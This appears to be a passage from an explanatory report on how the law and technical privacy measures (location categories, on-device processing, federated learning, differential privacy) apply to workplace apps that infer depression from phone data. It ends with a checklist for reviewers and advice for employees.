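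The company needs consent to collect the data for a stated purpose, unless the collection is necessary for something the person asked for. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling them requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. People can see their data and a list of the companies that received them, and can have the company and those recipients delete the data. They can also sue under the state's consumer protection law, whereas many state privacy laws leave enforcement to the attorney general.

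The exception is a serious problem for the invented staff. The Act protects "consumers", and a person "acting in an employment context" isn't one. An employee who joins a wellbeing programme through work could argue that she uses the app for her own health, in her own time. The employer would reply that she uses it as a member of staff. Anna would have a good claim if she had downloaded the app privately, but an uncertain one if her employer gave it to her.

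Other states have chosen different operative words.

| State law | What it protects | Covers an inferred depression score? | Covers employees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Health information, including inferences from other data | Yes | Not in an employment context |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information, including "inferences" that build a profile | Yes | Yes |
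| California, medical confidentiality law | "Inferred or diagnosed" mental disorders, in apps marketed for mental health services | Yes, for those apps | Depends on the app |
| Connecticut, Data Privacy Act | Data that a company "uses to identify" a health condition | Probably | No |
| Virginia, Consumer Data Protection Act | Data "revealing" a mental or physical health "diagnosis" | Doubtful | No |

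Under Virginia's wording, the strictest rules apply only if "probably depressed" is a diagnosis. A supplier's disclaimer that its app "doesn't diagnose any condition" could help it avoid those rules, even though the score would reveal just as much.

California's general law is the strongest of these for employees, because it has covered them fully since 2023. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences a company generated internally. The right to delete is narrower, since it covers information the business collected *from* the consumer, and a score comes from the company's own software. Ben could ask for a correction. If the company refused to change health information, he could add a written statement of up to 250 words to his record explaining about the baby.

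### Britain and China

Britain kept the GDPR's wording after leaving the EU, but British courts don't have to follow the Court's later rulings, including all three above. Under slightly narrower guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, an inference counts as special category data if it is reasonably certain. An "educated guess" doesn't count unless the organisation makes it in order to treat people differently. The invented app draws its conclusion on purpose, so it would probably fall under Article 9 in Britain too. A company that merely held revealing location data would be less likely to fall under Article 9 there than in the EU.

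The distinction has become more important since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxes the limits on decisions made solely by software but keeps strict ones for decisions that use special category data. If a British employer's software rejected Carla automatically, the limits that applied would depend on whether her score counted as special category data.

Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, defines sensitive information by the harm its misuse could easily cause, and its examples include medical health and a person's whereabouts. Location records are therefore sensitive before any software analyses them, whether or not they might reveal depression. A company needs a specific purpose, a real necessity and separate consent to process them. People can see, correct and delete their data.

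Article 13, however, lets employers process personal information without consent when this is necessary for human resources management under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract. It is doubtful that mood scoring could ever be necessary, but employees are in a poor position to challenge it. The law also allows state bodies to process data for their legal duties, often without telling the person. It is stricter than the GDPR about companies' location records but limits government surveillance much less.

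### The invented app in three places

The table applies these rules to the wellbeing app, which the employer offers outside any health plan. The last column describes a US state with neither a general privacy law nor a health-data law.

| | EU | Washington State | State without such a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label protected? | Yes, even if it is wrong | Yes for private users, uncertain for staff | Only indirectly, for example if the supplier breaks a promise |
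| Is consent needed? | Yes, explicit and free, which an employer will struggle to prove | Yes, unless necessary for a service the person requested | No general duty, though federal disability law requires medical questions in a wellness programme to be voluntary |
| Can the person see it? | Yes | Yes, with a list of recipients | No general right |
| Can they correct it? | Yes, if they can show it is wrong | No | No general right |
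| Can they delete it? | Usually, after withdrawing consent | Yes, including copies that others hold | Only if the company allows it |
| Is face analysis banned? | Yes | No | No |

Ben is worst off in the last column, because he has no way to discover the label. In Washington he can have a false score deleted but not corrected, which helps only if he finds out before somebody acts on it. In the EU he has all the legal rights he needs, but he depends on the employer to tell him about the score. If the employer hides it, he won't know to complain.

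### Enforcement, new rules and research

There is a good case that existing law is enough in the EU. The GDPR's definition of health data covers an inferred diagnosis, and its prohibition on processing such data applies even when the diagnosis is false. Under *Lindenapotheke*, member states may allow competitors to sue, so a rival app supplier could bring a case that no employee dares to bring. A new statute about inferred diagnoses would duplicate these protections. The EU lacks visible enforcement against this kind of product, as the three leading judgments concerned an ethics commission, a social network and a pharmacist. A regulator that asked a few suppliers to list the features they compute would probably achieve more than a new article in the GDPR.

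The same argument is much weaker for the United States. The FTC can't enforce a right of access that federal law doesn't give, and HIPAA doesn't cover most apps, however strictly officials apply it. A federal rule would need to copy Washington's definition, include employees and add a right of correction. New York's legislature passed a broad health privacy bill in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December after business groups objected to its scope. Washington's Act suggests that legislators can write such a law, but it isn't yet clear that companies can tell which of their ordinary records it covers.

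Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more ambitious change in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Before making a high-risk inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference matters for the decision, and how accurate the method is. The person could then challenge the result. The later rulings have partly addressed Wachter and Mittelstadt's complaint that EU law protected inputs better than conclusions, but no rule yet requires a supplier to show that its depression classifier works before it scores anyone. Such a duty would have stopped the Instagram classifiers at the first step, but it wouldn't help Anna, whose label is accurate.

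Some reformers want looser rules. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues for accepting a clear legal basis for AI development and the exception for sensitive data that appear incidentally in training. Developers need certainty, and a model trained on millions of posts will contain some people's health details however careful its makers are. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, replies that such exceptions would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data alike, and that a loose definition of research could cover commercial AI development. An employer's supplier would be tempted to call its product a study. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that predicts the package will weaken employees' data rights. It also notes that Uber drivers have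 requested their data to defend their rights at work.

Strict rules do limit research and care. Facebook excluded the EU from its suicide-prevention scanning because of data protection law, and nobody knows how many people in danger the scanning might have reached there. Studies that score people from public posts without asking them, as Guntuku and colleagues did, are harder to justify under Article 9.

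The law doesn't block the studies that would best show whether these tools work. Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR allows research under legal safeguards, and Washington's My Health My Data Act exempts much research that follows federal ethics rules. RADAR-MDD, a long-term study of patients' phones and wearables, ran in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands with participants' consent, mostly while the GDPR was in force. Strict rules pose the greatest risk to research on people who were never asked for consent.

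## Which protections work, and what they leave open

Ben can't use his legal rights against a score he never hears about, so his protection depends largely on how the invented supplier builds its app and how the employer runs it.

### Categories of place instead of coordinates

*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping no more than a task needs. An app could record that Anna spent three hours at places of recreation without recording which ones. Phan and Le (2026) tested this idea in *From Coordinates to Context* with software that works in two steps.

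1. A server that the researchers run looks up each coordinate in a stored copy of OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and replaces it with one of 103 types of place, such as "dormitory".
2. A fixed list assigns each type to one of seven categories: home, school, shop, workplace, recreation, travel and others. An LLM drew up the list without seeing any coordinates, and its choices matched the researchers' own for 91.3% of the types.

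Phan and Le then tried to re-identify people. They trained a program on data from some of each person's days, then used it to match the remaining days to the right person. They tested this on the 48 students in StudentLife and on 83 people in Beijing from GeoLife, a collection of GPS tracks. Each range below starts with the result for an attacker who already knows whose data they have for a fifth of the days and ends with the result for one who knows this for four fifths.

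| What the attacker has | StudentLife, right on first guess | GeoLife, right on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed types of place | Not tested | 96–99% |
| Simple statistics from coordinates | 57–73% | 51–63% |
| Seven categories | 15–25% | 36–47% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 2% | 1% |

The 96% and the 15% come from different datasets, so the categories didn't cut the attacker's success from 96% to 15%. In GeoLife, the weakest attacker's success fell from 96% to 36%, which is still about 30 times better than guessing. The coordinates row understates the risk from coordinates, because that attacker had only a few daily figures, such as the average latitude. Anyone with full coordinates can look up the types of place and do as well as the attacker in the first row.

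The loss of accuracy was small. A model that used the categories recognised whether a student felt stressed that day 67% of the time, compared with 68% for a model that also had class schedules and repeat visits. On students the models hadn't seen, both averaged 62%. Results varied so much between students that the test could easily have missed a small loss, and the models predicted daily stress rather than depression. But the finding fits Feng and colleagues' result that LLMs did best with a few broad weekly averages.

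The categories make it harder for a stranger to find Anna in a leaked file, but they don't protect Ben, because Phan and Le keep time at home as a feature and his 87.5% would look the same. They also point out that someone could change the LLM's instructions to single out medical facilities, which would turn a privacy measure into a record of clinic visits. They warn that a university could use stress data punitively, for example by calling "at-risk" students to mandatory meetings.

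### Processing on the phone

Phan and Le's server still receives the coordinates before it replaces them. A phone can replace them itself, and can calculate the score too. *FacePsy* (2024) describes a system that uses the phone's camera to look for signs of depression in facial behaviour and does all its processing on the device. The paper presents this as an improvement on systems like MoodCapture, which process face images on outside servers.

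Analyzing Anna's data on her phone protects her only if the score also stays there. If an app deletes her photos but sends "low mood: 82" to the supplier, that score can still harm her. If the app shows each score only to the person it describes, the panel considering Carla can't see hers, and Ben can dismiss a label that nobody else has seen. No other technical measure in this section can do as much about all three harms. On-device analysis may be less accurate if the phone can run only a smaller model, and an employer may not want to pay for results it can't see.

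### Federated learning

Somebody still has to train the model on many people's data. In *federated learning*, a server sends a model to each participant, called a client, which trains it on its own data. The client keeps the raw data and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages these changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process.

In *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) tested federated learning with 167 students in six countries who reported their mood about every half hour. The federated model used ten minutes of phone data around each report to predict whether the mood was positive, neutral or negative. Its AUC was 0.744 on students it hadn't seen, and it beat models trained on pooled data in every country except China, where it was barely better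 than guessing.

That doesn't show that federated learning improves accuracy, because the pooled models received only the features common to all six countries, while the federated model could also use features specific to each country. Two standard federated methods did no better than chance on the same data, and Kalpande and colleagues cite an earlier mood study in which federated training performed 10–15% worse than pooled training.

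The clients were also countries, not phones, so each country's student data was still stored in one place. If the invented supplier trained its model across several companies in this way, each employer could hold the raw records of its whole staff and truthfully say that no data had left the company.

Kalpande and colleagues acknowledge that the returned changes can leak information and that their method offers no formal guarantee against this. How serious the leak is depends mainly on whether the server is honest. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) assumed a server that follows the agreed procedure but studies what it receives, and found that it was unlikely to rebuild a client's images with modern models and realistic settings. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software,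 but they describe their tests in detail and say the result may not apply to other kinds of data.

Features such as hours of sleep and time at home are tabular data, which look more vulnerable. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) assumed a dishonest server that tampers with the model before sending it out. They recovered individual records exactly and could tell which recoveries were correct. Valadi and colleagues note that clients can detect some such tampering, but an employee's phone would have to run the check. If the supplier runs the server, Anna still has to trust the same company under federated learning.

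Federated learning also covers only training. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) points out that the finished model usually runs on a server, so the person being scored still has to send in their data. The paper proposes running the model on the device instead.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data, usually by adding random noise. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a promise that any outcome is about equally likely whether or not a given person takes part.

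Suppose the invented employer wants to know how many of its 10,000 staff have depression. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Anna, who has depression, has a 75% chance of saying yes, and Ben, who doesn't, has a 25% chance.

If 800 people have depression, the employer can expect 600 yeses from them and 2,300 from everyone else, or 2,900 in all. If nobody had depression, it would expect 2,500. Each person with depression adds half a yes on average, so the employer doubles the difference of 400 to estimate that 800 people have depression. By chance, this estimate would typically be off by about 87 people. In a team of six, it would typically be off by about two, so a manager would learn almost nothing.

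The strength of the promise is measured by a number called *epsilon* (ε). The probability of any result with a person's true data may be at most e^ε times its probability without that data, where e is about 2.72. In the coin example, the ratio is 75 ÷ 25 = 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. According to Near and Darais, the current consensus is that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases.

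Even so, a yes from Anna raises the estimated chance that she has depression from 8% to 21%, while a flag from the all-posts Instagram classifier raises it only to 10%. Her yes would therefore reveal more about her than the classifier's flag, even though her answer was scrambled to protect her.

Privacy losses also add up. If the staff repeated the survey every week with new coin tosses, Anna would say yes about three weeks in four, which would reveal her true answer, and the total ε after a year could reach 57. The blog *Ted is writing things* describes the same problem for an app that publishes protected statistics every day. Each release may be safe, but the total loss for a regular user has no upper limit. A wellbeing app can have this problem because it collects passive data continuously.

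The cost in accuracy varies widely between uses.

- In predicting heart disease, *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that an ε below 1 typically makes a model no better than guessing. The framework uses about 13.4. At that level a result could be some 660,000 times likelier with a person's data than without, so the formal promise is nearly empty, although the noise may still defeat some real attacks.
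- *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) created artificial records that imitate real data on college students' mental health, and found the best balance at an ε of 5, which allows a ratio of about 148.
- *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) found no significant loss of performance when it trained a support chatbot with more noise.

A supplier therefore has to test its own system rather than rely on another system's results. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) recommends testing both privacy and diagnostic performance after training, on varied datasets, in case the training has widened gaps between groups. Near and Darais warn that some methods create or magnify bias. An ethics board should be especially careful about this bias because depression models can already work less well for some groups, as Rai and colleagues found for Black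 Facebook users.

### Models that hide identity

Another approach is to train a model to predict mood while removing information that identifies the person. *Learning Language and Multimodal Privacy-Preserving Markers of Mood from Mobile Data* tested this on data from 17 teenagers. A simple program could identify the right teenager at least 87% of the time from their words, typing rhythm or app use alone. Only 28 of the 1,000 words in the analysis were names of people, places and the like, so deleting names wouldn't have solved the problem.

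The researchers trained an ordinary mood model, worked out which of its internal numbers depended on the person's identity, and retrained it while adding random noise to those numbers. A program given the model's internal numbers could identify the right teenager 71% of the time before the change and 34% after it. The F1 score for mood fell only from 59.6 to 58.5 out of 100, but with typing rhythm alone it fell from 51 to 42.

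Guessing would be right about 6% of the time, so people are far from anonymous at 34%. The method has no formal guarantee, and a more sophisticated program might recover more. The method could help a university share a trained model, but it wouldn't protect Anna if the app runs under her staff login, because her employer would already know whose score it was.

### Rules inside the organisation

**Separating the scorer from the decision-maker.** An outside counselling service or a company doctor could hold the scores and refuse to release them to managers. This would not reduce accuracy, and it would protect both Anna and Carla while the separation held. Ben would still be falsely labelled, but a clinician could ask him about it and learn about the baby. The software has to enforce the separation as well as the policy. At Cerebral, former employees allegedly kept their access to patients'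 records.

**Minimum group sizes.** A minimum of five or ten people per average didn't protect Anna when she went on holiday, because the manager could subtract one week's total from another's. A better rule also applies the minimum to changes in the group, so the dashboard shows nothing new if fewer than ten people have joined or left since the last average. Adding random noise to the averages can help too. Gary Howarth, one of the scientists behind the final 2025 version of the guidelines, told NIST that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. With scores from 0 to 100 and an ε of 1 per release, the noise would shift a six-person team's average by about 17 points, enough to hide the 12-point change that exposed Anna, but would shift a 500-person division's average by only about 0.2 points. A dashboard that is safe for Anna is therefore useless for managing a small team,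 and the employer should show only large groups.

**Deletion dates.** Shortening a record does little to prevent re-identification, but a score that the supplier deleted in March can't be stolen later or shown to a promotion panel in June. The deletion date has to cover scores, backups and copies held by other companies as well as the raw recordings.

**Independent audit.** An outside review can affect whether a project continues. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Valadi and colleagues report that Sweden's privacy authority reviewed the pilot and concluded that the shared models might expose patients' information, and the project wasn't extended. They regard this as a loss to patients and say the authority has since become more open to such methods. Auditors need access to the system itself, and audit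 requirements need enforcement, which New York City has struggled to provide for hiring tools.

The contract should **bar secondary use** by listing the permitted uses and forbidding all others, including training other products. BetterHelp allegedly placed no such limits on the advertising platforms. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, so the employer also needs to know who else receives the data. This rule protects Carla best, as long as promotion isn't a permitted use.

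### Protecting the data or the person

Most of the technical measures protect the people whose data went into a model or a file, but the harm to Anna, Ben and Carla comes from what is inferred about them. Near and Darais write that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you". A developer could train a depression classifier on volunteers with a very small ε, so that it revealed almost nothing specific to any one volunteer. The employer could still use it to infer whether Anna is depressed, even though her data was never used in training.

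For Ben, noise can only make a false label more likely. Raw data is still worth protecting, because messages and clinic visits can reveal more than a weak score, and anyone who steals recordings can use them to produce new scores for years. But a supplier's description of its encryption doesn't answer questions about the score.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can work through these questions in order and stop at the first failure that the supplier can't fix.

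| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does anyone need the inference? | Compare it with offering staff a voluntary questionnaire | The supplier can't say what the phone data add |
| 2. Does it work on people like these? | Get recall and specificity from people and years outside the training data, for each group, and calculate precision at the local base rate | One overall accuracy figure, or precision from a sample in which half the people were depressed |
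| 3. Does it need all this data? | Remove or coarsen one data stream at a time and measure the loss | Nobody has tried, or accuracy hardly changes |
| 4. What leaves the phone? | Have an engineer record the app's network traffic | Raw data or scores in traffic from an "on-device" app |
| 5. Can someone re-identify people? | Ask a person who knows the staff rota to match the records to names | Success well above guessing |
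| 6. How strong is the differential privacy, if claimed? | Ask for the total ε per person per year | No number, or a figure for one day or one release |
| 7. Who can see a score? | Log in as a manager, then subtract one week's dashboard from the next | Either method reveals a person's score |
| 8. Can a person see, dispute and delete it? | Enrol a test user and make all three requests | The score survives in a backup or at another company |
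| 9. Who can stop the system? | Read the contract for permitted uses, audit rights and an end date | Only the supplier can inspect it |

The first two questions come before the privacy tests because a supplier can pass all of those tests even if its scores are wrong nine times in ten.

### What an individual can do

Anyone offered such an app can ask in writing whether it estimates mood or mental health, and who receives the result. A vague answer is a good reason to decline. Someone who installs the app can leave their Instagram account unlinked and refuse access to their location and calendar.

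People who turn off a permission also have to ask the supplier to delete the data it already holds. The request should specifically mention scores and inferences, because the supplier may otherwise delete only the raw records. Whether the supplier must comply depends largely on where the person lives.

Someone worried about their mood can answer the two PHQ-2 questions on paper and take the result to a doctor, so the employer has no data to store.

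These steps have limits, since Anna can't remove herself from Carla's calendar and an employee who refuses alone may attract attention. Staff are less exposed if they refuse or ask questions together, through a union or works council where they have one. They can also ask to see the reviewer's test results before anyone installs the app.
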